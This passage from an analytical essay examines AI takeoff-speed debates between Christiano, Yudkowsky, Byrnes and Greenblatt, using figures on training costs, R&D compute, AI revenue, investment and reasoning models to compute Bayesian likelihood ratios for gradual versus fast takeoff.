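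Capital expenditure across the industry is even larger. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) put expected AI capital expenditure by the "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest cloud data centers, at nearly $700 billion for the year. Some of that pays for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems rather than new computing power. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI capital expenditure by all companies was approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion, almost 1% of world output and about 3% of US output. Hyperscalers had been increasing theirs by about 70% a year and were on course, by the third quarter of 2026, to spend more than their businesses brought in.

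Total investment has been growing about 1.7-fold a year, while the cost of the largest runs has grown 2- to 3.5-fold a year. The largest runs could outpace the total because they started as a very small part of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20–30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the share was probably under half with the AI labs inside Google and Meta included. The rest went to smaller developers, to recommending posts and advertisements, and to many other uses. A leading lab can keep growing faster than the industry only until it uses most of the compute the industry builds.

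### Spending outside the final run

The cost of a named model usually means the cost of its final training run, which produced the released version. Before that run, developers pay for smaller-scale experiments, synthetic training data and models they never release. Cottier and colleagues assumed that, for the models they studied, the earlier work and the final run together took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run alone.

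More recent company accounts point to a much larger multiple. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of released models. The $5 billion comes from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the last months of the year. It also depends on a guess about how OpenAI spread its research costs over time.

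Data from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, made it possible to check whether OpenAI was unusual. Both sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their spending on compute for research and development. Both also publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate the size of the final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the cost of these runs by dividing each model's training compute by the effective speed of a chip to get chip-hours, then multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. They matched each company's spending to models released about a quarter later, because companies pay for compute before they release the model.

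Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding that model lowers the share to about 12%, but this is an underestimate because Denain and Wu could not also remove the research behind Hailuo from the total. Z.ai's published spending figure covers only the computing it bought from other companies, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

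All three companies spent at least three-quarters of their research compute budgets on work other than final training runs, although they operate at very different scales and in two countries. A final run that cost $500 million may therefore belong to a research program that spent several billion dollars on computing in the same year. Companies behind the leaders might need fewer experiments, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax's spending fits that explanation and Z.ai's does not, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

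This multiple compares spending. The multiple for operations is probably smaller, because chips stand idle more often between experiments than during a planned final run. The multiple of 1.2–4 for older models covers the development of one model, while the multiple of about 10 for OpenAI in 2024 also includes basic research and work on models that were never released. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that experiments have come to dominate.

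### From $100 million to $1 billion

Yudkowsky proposed in 2021 that Christiano's view rules out anyone spending $1 billion on computing for the key path to AGI before someone else has spent $100 million on it. If the cost of the largest run grows by a factor g each year, it takes ln 10 / ln g years to rise tenfold, which is 1.8 years at 3.5-fold growth and 2.6 years at the older study's 2.4-fold growth. Smooth growth doesn't guarantee that Yudkowsky's condition holds, because one company could set every record while everyone else stays more than a factor of ten behind.

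The date of the first $100 million training run depends on how the cost is calculated. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million, two and a half times the depreciation estimate. Estimates for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra differ even more. Cottier and colleagues put its cost at $30 million, while Voronoi's *Google Spends the Most on AI Model Training* reports that the AI Index, an annual survey, put it at $192 million based on rental prices.

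| Released | Model | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $40 million | depreciation and energy (Cottier and colleagues) |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | over $100 million | Altman's statement (Fortune) |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | $30 million | depreciation and energy (Cottier and colleagues) |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | $192 million | rental prices (Voronoi) |
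| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | about $390 million | rental prices, middle of Epoch AI's ranges |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | $490 million | both methods (Epoch AI) |

If GPT-4 was the first $100 million training run, the 3.5-fold annual trend puts the first $1 billion run at the beginning of 2025, and the 2.4-fold trend puts it near the end of that year. No $1 billion run has appeared in public estimates. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the highest training cost in Epoch AI's database, in 2023 dollars. As of July 2026, that cost was still in the hundreds of millions, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4, which works out to only about twofold growth a year over 40 months. But the $100 million starting point is based on Altman's figure, which uses different accounting from the database. Starting instead from $40 million for GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues expected the largest publicly announced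 model to cost $1 billion by the start of 2027, which is still possible.

A developer may already have spent $1 billion on a single training run without outsiders being able to tell. At $2 per H100-hour, that would take 500 million H100-hours, which Colossus 2 could supply in two weeks. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026. If half of that served customers and a tenth of the remainder went to final training runs, as at OpenAI in earlier years, Anthropic would be spending about $2 billion a year on final runs, which could be for one very large model or several smaller ones.

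Other companies had reached $100 million before any $1 billion run became public, whichever date is right for the first $1 billion run. At rental prices, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all passed $100 million by early 2025. xAI's Grok 3 is the least certain case, but 10^26 operations on H100 chips at 40% utilization cost about $140 million. Yudkowsky's wording could also cover all the computing for a line of research, including experiments. On that reading, OpenAI passed $1 billion no later than 2024, when it spent about $5 billion. Anthropic, which was training the same kind of model, had already spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, though some of that went to serving customers.

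The leading labs have also stayed close in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents (90% interval 1.25–2.19 million) and Google DeepMind had 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million), so either could have had the most. It estimates 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, which puts OpenAI at less than three times the capacity of the fifth-placed lab. OpenAI's capacity had grown 17-fold in the previous two years, and at that rate it would triple in about nine months.

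The largest individual runs have not always been so close in compute. Epoch AI found that in the median year since 2010, only three notable models used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. If that count includes the largest run, two others came within the factor of ten that Yudkowsky's test allows. In some years the margin was small, and a lab could have broken the pattern with one unusually large run. Several companies now have enough chips to match such a run within a year, provided they can see that it is worthwhile.

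## How far growing revenue and investment shift the odds

In the 2021 conversations, nobody estimated how probable large AI revenue would be if takeoff were fast. Christiano later proposed a number in an online discussion with Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects AGI to be more like the brain than like today's language models. The discussion is probably from early 2023, because Christiano guessed in it that large, general deep-learning systems would earn around $1 billion that year.

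### Christiano's calculation

Christiano compared the two views by how large AI's yearly impact becomes before growth turns explosive. He measured that impact mainly by AI revenue, because it gives evidence sooner than world output does.

On the gradual view, he wrote, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before explosive growth, so their revenue has to pass every lower level first. On the fast view, annual revenue before explosive growth peaks at a lower level, but he did not know how much lower. He assumed the peak could be anywhere from $10 million, the scale of "ten people in a basement", to $10 trillion, a little below the gradual view's figure. He used a log-uniform distribution, which gave each of the six orders of magnitude a probability of one sixth.

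Suppose revenue passes some level L and no takeoff has happened. Fast takeoffs that would have begun at a lower level are now ruled out, and the share that remains is

P(revenue passes L | fast takeoff) = (13 − log₁₀ L) / 6

where L is in dollars a year and 13 is the logarithm of $10 trillion. On the gradual view the probability is 1, so the likelihood ratio in favor of gradual takeoff is 6 / (13 − log₁₀ L). At $1 billion a year, two of the six orders of magnitude are gone and the ratio is 6/4, or 3/2. At $100 billion, four are gone and the ratio is 3.

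Christiano was willing to raise the ceiling to $100 trillion for anyone who wanted to be more generous to the fast view. That adds a seventh order of magnitude, which revenue has not reached, so every ratio falls. The table shows the results for both ceilings, starting from even odds.

| Yearly revenue passed | Ratio, $10 trillion ceiling | Probability of gradual takeoff | Ratio, $100 trillion ceiling | Probability of gradual takeoff |
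|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 60% | 1.4 | 58% |
| $10 billion | 2 | 67% | 1.75 | 64% |
| $100 billion | 3 | 75% | 2.3 | 70% |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 86% | 3.5 | 78% |
| $10 trillion | no limit | 100% | 7 | 88% |

The ratios are cumulative, so someone who had already moved to 60% when revenue passed $1 billion should multiply the odds by 2 at $100 billion, which gives 75%. Multiplying by the full 3 would count the first two orders of magnitude twice.

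Each tenfold increase shifts the odds more than the one before. With the lower ceiling, going from $1 billion to $10 billion multiplies the odds by 1.33, while going from $100 billion to $1 trillion doubles them. This is because each increase removes the same share of the original possibilities, which is a growing share of those that are left.

### Current revenue on this scale

OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of the revenue in Christiano's category. The two companies earned 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, according to an analysis by The Information reported in The Decoder.

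Anthropic reported annualized revenue of $81 billion as of October 31 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*). The company multiplies its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscription fees, so one strong month raises the figure quickly. Under standard accounting rules, its revenue for July to September was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year, which was twelve times its revenue in the same months of 2025. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*.

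The two figures total about $130 billion, but the companies count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that Anthropic's method would put OpenAI at about $70 billion, which brings the total to $150 billion.

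Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that the whole generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026, after removing double counting. The total is probably higher now, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 47% between the second quarter and the third. In October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the combined AI revenue of China's top six developers at only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

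These differences are small on a log scale, so they barely change the likelihood ratio. With a $10 trillion ceiling, the ratio is 3.2 at $130 billion, 3.4 at $175 billion and 3.9 at $300 billion. With the higher ceiling, it ranges from 2.4 to 2.8. At $175 billion, someone who started with even odds would now give gradual takeoff a 77% probability, or 72% with the higher ceiling.

The choice of what to count matters more. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four widely quoted figures for 2025, from $37 billion for American businesses' spending on generative AI to Gartner's $1.478 trillion for AI spending worldwide. In Christiano's formula, the lowest figure gives a ratio of 2.5 and the highest gives 7.2. The sum of AI vendors' disclosed revenue, $100–135 billion for the same year, comes closer to what Christiano had in mind than either. The lowest figure leaves out consumers and every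 other country, and the highest is far too broad.

Revenue has also exceeded Christiano's forecast. He thought it was on track to reach $10 billion within two or three years, "if not faster", and it is now more than ten times that. He also said that the technology of the time could earn $10–100 billion a year without further progress, so the current level would not have astonished him. If revenue kept growing 3.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for OpenAI before its recent plateau, it would go from $175 billion to $1 trillion in about 17 months, and the ratio would reach 6. Growth may be slower than that, since Anthropic warned investors that its own growth will slow, possibly sharply.

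### Revenue or cost

Christiano suspected that cost might be a more reliable measure than revenue. Revenue depends heavily on accounting questions that don't matter for takeoff, such as whether a transaction happens inside one company or between two. If a search company builds a model to improve its own results, nobody records a sale. If it buys the same service from an outside lab, the lab records revenue, even though the effect on the world is the same. The $20 billion gap between two legitimate figures for OpenAI is a milder case of this problem.

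He thought cost would be especially useful if large technology companies put most of what their AI produced back into their own business, or if investors competed to supply computing power. Competition pushes prices down toward cost, so revenue would lag behind the systems' usefulness.

But people can spend money on something that turns out to be worth little. AI capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year, which would give a ratio of 6 in the table, against 3.4 for revenue. Whether the higher ratio is justified depends on whether investors are right about the future, and current results do not settle that. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic went back to an operating loss as its revenue rose to $17 billion. Revenue is the more cautious choice for estimating the impact AI has already had, even if it misses what companies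 do with AI internally.

### Whether fast takeoff predicts anything about language models

Byrnes rejected the calculation at its first step. He thought fast takeoff was probable, and he defined it as less than two years between when people widely know how AGI algorithms can basically work and when AI transforms everything. He also thought nobody had yet built even a precursor of AGI, and he did not count large language models as one. He therefore took Christiano to be asking how much money a certain kind of ordinary software would make. In his view, fast takeoff has no bearing on that question, so Christiano should not have supplied a log-uniform distribution and called it the fast view's prediction.

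Byrnes's analogy was the law of conservation of energy, which can't tell anyone the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be silly to claim that the law implicitly predicts a half-life somewhere between a femtosecond and the lifetime of the universe, with equal probability for each order of magnitude, and then to count it against the law when the measured value rules out part of that range. A physicist would use conservation of energy to predict the total energy of the decay products, and other knowledge of nuclear physics to predict the half-life. Byrnes likewise would forecast language-model revenue from what the models can do and how large the relevant markets are. He did not know what figure he would arrive at, but he objected to having one attributed to him.

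The analogy shows that a theory can make no prediction about a measurement. The measurement can still change the theory's odds if a rival theory predicted it. Conservation of energy has no serious rival that predicts tritium's half-life, but if one had predicted the right value in advance, physicists would have to consider that rival somewhat more likely. Gradual takeoff does require large AI revenue before the end. If the gradual view had made today's revenue certain, and Byrnes's other beliefs had given it a probability of 40%, the revenue would favor gradual takeoff by a ratio of 2.5, even though nobody had derived the 40% from fast takeoff. Byrnes is right that this probability has to come from his whole set of beliefs about AI and markets, but he still needs a number and never gave one.

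### The limit on earlier impact

Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed has to include a limit on what AI does before AGI. If systems that are not AGI transform the world first, takeoff was slow, and AGI in Byrnes's sense matters much less for reducing the risks from AI. Byrnes could hold any view about AGI, but if he drew a conclusion about takeoff speed from it, he was predicting that other AI would have less than about $10 trillion of impact first. Growing revenue must therefore become evidence against the prediction at some point below that figure.

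Christiano accepted that the evidence might not count yet. Byrnes might have thought only the last step, from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, was improbable. In that case he expected everything that has happened so far, so the likelihood ratio today is 1 and the whole update is still to come. The ratio would be 2 at about $3.2 trillion a year, which is halfway through the step on a log scale.

Byrnes found it plausible that AI that falls short of AGI might end up about as important as the internet, the car or the printing press and then level off. He thought the internet's economic impact was more than $10 trillion, which Christiano doubted. An impact of that size is huge by everyday standards, but Byrnes did not think it would change how people should prepare for AGI. He thought people care about slow takeoff because smaller failures would come first and resemble the later catastrophic ones,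 and because AGI would arrive in a world so changed that today's plans no longer make sense. Language models could match the internet's importance without making either of those things true. Christiano thought that at $10 trillion the world would probably have changed a great deal and prepared for AI, which is much of what matters about a slow takeoff.

He then asked Byrnes for a probability distribution over where the leveling off would happen, and for a principle that allows an impact of $1 trillion but rules out $10 trillion. Byrnes offered no such principle for the economic limit, but he described abilities he thought language models lacked, above all the ability to keep inventing new concepts and correcting their own mistakes without drifting into error. He expected the models mainly to assist skilled people. That is a reason to expect some limit, but it doesn't establish the limit's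 dollar value, since assisting every skilled worker in the world could be worth a great deal.

Christiano saw one realistic way to expect a fast takeoff without predicting anything about existing systems, which is to think that AGI is coming very soon and that other AI can't grow quickly enough to matter before then. Revenue growth since 2023 makes the second claim harder to believe. If Christiano's guess of $1 billion for 2023 was about right, revenue has grown more than a hundredfold in roughly three years, and another hundredfold increase at that pace would take it past $10 trillion.

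If takeoff speed is defined by AI's impact before the transition, Christiano has the stronger argument here, because a "fast" takeoff then means that this impact stays below some limit. He spreads the possible limits evenly, which is only one guess about where people who expect a fast takeoff would put them. In 2021 Yudkowsky objected mainly to revenue in the trillions, so for someone who shares his reasons, most of the evidence would come from revenue above today's level.

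### Whether the early revenue was obvious

Byrnes also objected to treating revenue at the bottom of the range as evidence for gradual takeoff. He said the gradual view comes with an obvious prediction, that AI will become an industry worth more than $1 billion a year, and a controversial one, that it will pass $100 trillion. By both common sense and Bayes' rule, he argued, we should ignore the obvious prediction when it comes true.

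Byrnes used language translation, an industry he put at $60 billion a year, to argue that nobody reasonable could have expected AI revenue to stay below $1 billion forever. Tourists were already using a crude translation website in the 1990s, he reasoned, so everyone had known for decades that software could do some of that work. He admitted that he was guessing what people used to find obvious and hadn't checked.

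He seems to be right about the first $1 billion. If the fast view's range starts at $1 billion instead of $10 million, it covers four orders of magnitude, and passing $1 billion gives a ratio of exactly 1. Passing $100 billion then gives a ratio of 2 instead of Christiano's 3, and today's $175 billion gives 2.3 instead of 3.4. The objection therefore lowers the current ratio by about a third.

Byrnes's argument also weakens as revenue grows. The translation industry was a good reason to expect AI revenue of a few billion dollars, or perhaps tens of billions if machines did most of the translating. AI revenue is now well over twice what Byrnes thought the whole translation industry was worth. To argue that this much revenue was obvious in advance, he would need a longer list of jobs that people already expected software to do.

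Christiano doubted that even the early progress had been obvious. It had not been clear to him beforehand that training a network to imitate people would produce systems that could handle customer support, write marketing copy or help programmers. He considered revenue a reasonable indicator of how general the systems were and how much work they had automated. If it rose every year, he would become more skeptical of a fundamental divide between these systems and AGI. He said a determined critic could still insist "it's not real strong cognition" until the very end.

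Byrnes conceded that anyone surprised by language models, himself included, should change their mind about them, but he asked what the $1 billion added after that. The sum was small compared with an information technology industry of more than $1 trillion a year, and companies spent far more on things like support contracts for the Linux operating system. He was mostly surprised that the figure was so low.

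Counting revenue as evidence on top of demonstrated capabilities is partly double counting. Someone who has watched a model write working software already expects people to pay for it, so the payments are less surprising. They are still some evidence, because impressive demonstrations can fail to turn into paid work. Regulation, unreliability or slow adoption could all have kept revenue down, and Yudkowsky had expected regulation to do so across most of the economy.

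Christiano also used the same record to test a different claim, that scaling up deep learning will transform the world soon. He thought rapid growth in revenue and investment was almost certain if the claim was true and perhaps 25% likely otherwise, which he called generous. The growth would then be about 4 times as likely if the claim was true, enough to raise his earlier probability from 25% (odds of 1:3) to 57% (odds of 4:3). He reported moving to 50%, slightly less than his own figures imply. This update bears on Byrnes's position, which depends on a new kind of algorithm arriving, but it is not a direct estimate of takeoff speed, because deep learning could still transform the world abruptly.

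### An estimate of two to one

A much simpler estimate appeared in 2025, in a reply to a later essay in which Byrnes again defended a sudden takeoff. The reply is evidently by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, since it links to his essay on the effects of more compute as the writer's own. Greenblatt argued that people who expect a sudden takeoff make almost no prediction about investment or economic impact beforehand, and that Yudkowsky at least had expected little impact. People who expect a more continuous takeoff do predict massive investment. Since massive investment has happened, Greenblatt estimated that it favors the more continuous view by something like 2:1.

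For instance, the investment might have had a probability of 90% under the gradual view and 45% under the sudden view. Greenblatt did not derive the ratio from a distribution, and its match with Christiano's table at $10 billion is a coincidence. But both forecasters get a modest ratio because they assume that a view that predicts little gives middling probabilities to most outcomes.

How far such a ratio shifts a person's forecast depends on their starting probability. The next table shows the probability of fast takeoff before and after the evidence for three ratios: Greenblatt's, the 3.4 that today's revenue gives on Christiano's original assumptions, and the 6 that he would assign at $1 trillion.

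| Starting probability of fast takeoff | After a ratio of 2 | After 3.4 | After 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 23% | 14% |
| 90% | 82% | 73% | 60% |
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 94% |

Someone who is 99% confident in a fast takeoff has odds of 99:1, and halving those odds to 49.5:1 lowers their probability by about one percentage point. It would take almost seven independent pieces of evidence this strong to bring that person down to 50%. Greenblatt also concluded that the update makes little difference to anyone who was very confident. But someone who starts at 50% ends up thinking a gradual takeoff is twice as likely as a fast one.

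Two people can agree on how strong the investment is as evidence and still disagree about takeoff. Yudkowsky's or Byrnes's continued confidence after years of record spending does not alone prove that they have ignored the evidence. A critic has to show either that the investment is stronger evidence than they allow or that they were too confident to begin with.

Greenblatt gave about 3% to an extreme version of sudden takeoff, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips takes an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. Undoing a 2:1 update would raise that only to about 6%. He relied more on the progress he had seen in machine learning, his expectation that new abilities will first appear at high levels of compute, and the general pattern that a poor version of a technology comes before a good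 one. He did not consider the 3% very stable, and said he would go slightly higher out of respect for people who find the scenario more likely.

Greenblatt's 2:1 estimate is also more than a year old, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue has grown twelvefold since the third quarter of 2025. On Christiano's original assumptions, a tenfold rise to today's $175 billion multiplies the odds by a further 1.6. That factor does not apply directly to Greenblatt's estimate, which is about investment, but 2:1 may now be somewhat low.

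### Revenue, investment and compute are one chain

Growth in revenue, investment and training compute are not three independent pieces of evidence about takeoff speed. Suppose a forecaster judges that the growth in each was twice as probable under gradual takeoff as under fast takeoff. Multiplying the three ratios gives 8, which would lower a 90% probability of fast takeoff to 53%. Counting the growth once, with a ratio of 2, would lower it only to 82%.

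The multiplication is valid only if the three are independent of one another on each view, and they aren't, because each helps cause the next. Investors put money into AI because they see or expect revenue. The money buys chips, developers use the chips to train better models, and better models bring in more revenue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project predict the leading developer's revenue from its models' capability, which they calculate from training compute and improvements in algorithms.

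The same money can be counted as investment in an AI lab, then as the lab's spending on compute, and then as a cloud provider's AI revenue. Amazon and Alphabet, for example, own large stakes in Anthropic and also sell it computing power. Ehsan points out that the two companies get some of their investment back when Anthropic pays for cloud services, and it is hard to tell how much Anthropic would buy from them without that investment.

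The correct method is to ask how probable each observation was given the ones already counted. With invented but reasonable numbers:

- Massive investment has a probability of 0.9 on the gradual view and 0.45 on the fast view, a ratio of 2.
- Given that investment, much larger training runs have a probability of 0.95 on both views, a ratio of 1.
- Given both, today's revenue has a probability of 0.8 on the gradual view and 0.6 on the fast view, a ratio of 1.33.

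The product is 2.7, about a third of the 8 that naive multiplication gave. Compute adds nothing in this example because a company that has bought chips will use them whichever view is right. Revenue adds a little because investors might have been wrong, and customers decided for themselves whether to pay. Different numbers would change the product, but it is hard to find plausible ones that bring it near 8.

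### Why the evidence runs one way

Every ratio so far favors gradual takeoff, and Christiano himself raised the worry that the method could never favor the other side. He replied with a comparison. Alice thinks the world will end in exactly ten years, and Bob thinks it will end at a random moment during those ten years. If the world is still here after five years, half the times Bob considered possible have passed, so the ratio is 2 in Alice's favor. After nine years it is 10. Bob has made no mistake, but the ratio can only move toward Alice while the world continues.

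If a fast takeoff could begin at any level of AI revenue, then each level reached without one is slight evidence against the fast-takeoff hypothesis. In Christiano's calculation, only a fast takeoff itself would be evidence for it.

The calculation is still unbiased. Suppose someone gives fast and gradual takeoff even odds before knowing whether revenue will reach $1 billion. One third of fast takeoffs begin below that level, so the chance of seeing one is half of a third, or one sixth, and seeing one would raise the probability of fast takeoff to 100%. In the other five sixths of cases, revenue passes $1 billion and the probability falls to 40%. The weighted average is 50%, the same as the starting probability. Forecasters should therefore expect frequent small shifts toward gradual takeoff and a rare, complete shift toward fast takeoff, although nobody would survive to make the latter revision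 if Yudkowsky is right about how fast takeoff ends.

Even if takeoff turns out to be fast, people should therefore see a long run of small updates toward gradual takeoff first. The ratio in the table already includes every level that revenue has passed, so the length of this run is not additional evidence.

The calculation also contains no dates, so a stall in revenue doesn't change the ratio. The industry is still above $100 billion after OpenAI's two months of flat revenue. To count stagnation as evidence for fast takeoff, a forecaster would have to say how quickly revenue should grow under each view, and neither Christiano's even spread nor Greenblatt's 2:1 includes such a rate.

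## How the same spending record can fit a fast takeoff

A forecaster can agree that heavy investment favors gradual takeoff and still expect a fast one. Most of the money may be going into the wrong methods, while a cheap method that few people work on produces the decisive advance. Or the money may bring powerful AI before the rest of the economy has time to change, which would make takeoff fast by Christiano's output test. The arrival of reasoning models helps test the first possibility, and measurements of AI's effect on output are evidence about the second.

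### What the first reasoning models cost

In 2021 nobody could point to a clear example of Yudkowsky's decisive prototype "off to one side" of the main investment. A partial example came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Developers make a reasoning model by taking a language model already trained on a huge amount of human text and training it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts difficult problems, many in mathematics and programming, gets feedback on its solutions, and learns to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

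OpenAI has not published how much compute this stage took for o1. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, disclosed much more about R1, a reasoning model with very similar test scores. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimates that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. That compute was a fifth of what DeepSeek had used to train the underlying model, and only twice what OpenAI had used for GPT-3 in 2020. Leading labs often spent tens of millions of dollars on the initial training of one model, according to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that every company was still spending little on the new stage, and that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

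Some developers used even less compute. Nvidia's reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra took under 1% of the compute used to train its base model, and Microsoft's for Phi-4-reasoning took under 0.01%. But both companies also trained on reasoning generated by other reasoning models, so these figures show how little compute a developer needs to copy the method rather than invent it. OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, and none of these figures include failed experiments.

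Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more initial training earlier models would have needed to match the scores of reasoning models. GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed about nine times as much to match o1 on PhD-level science questions. Across several tests and models, the central estimate was tenfold, with a range from no gain to a hundredfold, while the reasoning stage probably added less than 20% to training compute. Part of the gain came from longer thinking when answering. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI attributed the gain about equally to training and to longer thinking, which made the model's output 10 to 20 times as long.

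### A small jump, then a steeper climb

Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one capabilities index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table shows the record before reasoning models and the first releases afterwards.

| Model | Developer | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | 136.6 |
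| o1 | OpenAI | December 17, 2024 | 142.7 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 20, 2025 | 139.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | January 21, 2025 | 136.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 24, 2025 | 141.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 31, 2025 | 144.6 |

DeepSeek passed OpenAI's first reasoning models a little over four months after their release, and Google took the record in under seven.

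Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the non-reasoning ones. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 points and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6. The non-reasoning line rises by 6 points a year, so the gap equals roughly nine months of progress at that pace, though the uncertainty ranges around the two lines overlap. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year, so about a year after the release the gap had grown to roughly two years of progress at the non-reasoning pace.

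Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked for the same break in four measures of capability and found a speed-up in three. A jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep fit best, but several smoothly accelerating curves also fit well. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best because a computer can check the answers. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the change to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The data are better evidence for faster progress than for a sudden jump in September 2024.

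### Side prototype or continuous step

Judged by cost, the reasoning stage was close to what Yudkowsky had in mind, since it took a tiny share of the industry's spending and had an outsized effect. But one of the best-funded labs developed it and applied it to a model that had already taken a great deal of investment to build, and rivals with strong models of their own caught up within months. Christiano had accepted that his view requires the decisive research to be in the mainstream, as this research was.

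Christiano also wanted the decisive method to be well funded before it mattered, and whether it was depends on how the method is defined. Investors had put billions into "training large language models", but very little by 2024 into "reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning". Yudkowsky's billion-dollar test has the same ambiguity, though there is no public sign that any lab spent $1 billion on the reasoning stage before others had spent $100 million. Reasoning models fit both descriptions, because the new method was cheap but could work only on top of large language models that were expensive to train. The case supports the gradual view somewhat more, because nobody got far ahead.

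The case is evidence against treating steady growth in compute as a sign of steady growth in capability. As far as outsiders could measure, the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year both before and after September 2024, but the capability index began rising more than twice as fast. A forecaster could not have predicted that acceleration from the size of training runs alone.

Heavy investment also helped the new method spread. Labs already had the chips to scale it up and could move them from other work. OpenAI's o3 came out four months after o1 and used ten times as much compute, a figure that almost certainly covers only the reasoning stage. At that pace, a reasoning stage the size of R1's would reach 10^26 FLOP, the scale of the largest runs in early 2025, in about nine months. Epoch AI expected compute growth to fall back to about fourfold a year once the reasoning stage caught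 up with the largest runs, and thought progress might slow too. The 14-point trend nevertheless held into June 2026.

Heavy spending on data centers can make a fast takeoff more likely. If someone finds a cheap method with much larger returns than reasoning training, they can scale it up within months because they won't have to build the data centers first. Rivals could do the same. By mid-August 2026, the best models of eight developers were within 7.3 points of one another on Epoch AI's index, a gap of about six months at the current pace. A six-month lead is modest when progress takes years, but it might be decisive if a new method compressed years of progress into weeks.

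### How likely a larger jump is

In the 2025 comment that contains his 2:1 estimate, Greenblatt also estimated the probability of a larger jump, in which a new paradigm or a burst of algorithmic progress delivers at least two years of ordinary AI progress at once. He put the probability at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% at any time before extreme superintelligence. He equated such a jump with perhaps a 400-fold rise in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, though he warned that the figure may mean little if current approaches have limits that scale cannot remove. He thought that more compute, more researchers and partly automated research all make such a jump more plausible, and that people in AI safety tend to underrate it.

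Reasoning models fall short of his threshold. A 400-fold rise in two years is 20-fold a year, so a tenfold gain equals about nine months of growth at that rate, and the hundredfold gain at the top of Epoch AI's range equals only a year and a half. The nine-month estimate matches the jump in the capabilities index, but this is weak confirmation because both estimates come from test scores. To meet the threshold, a new method would have to be worth about 40 times as much compute as reasoning training was on the central estimate. One case cannot establish how often such methods turn up, but it shows that cheap ideas can still bring large gains in a field that already employs thousands of researchers.

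Greenblatt gives a 3% chance to a small team reaching superintelligence in under two weeks, which is much further from anything that has happened so far. At 40% utilization, 32 H100 chips perform about 1.5 × 10^22 operations in two weeks. That is a fortieth of what R1's reasoning stage took, and DeepSeek began that stage with a strong model.

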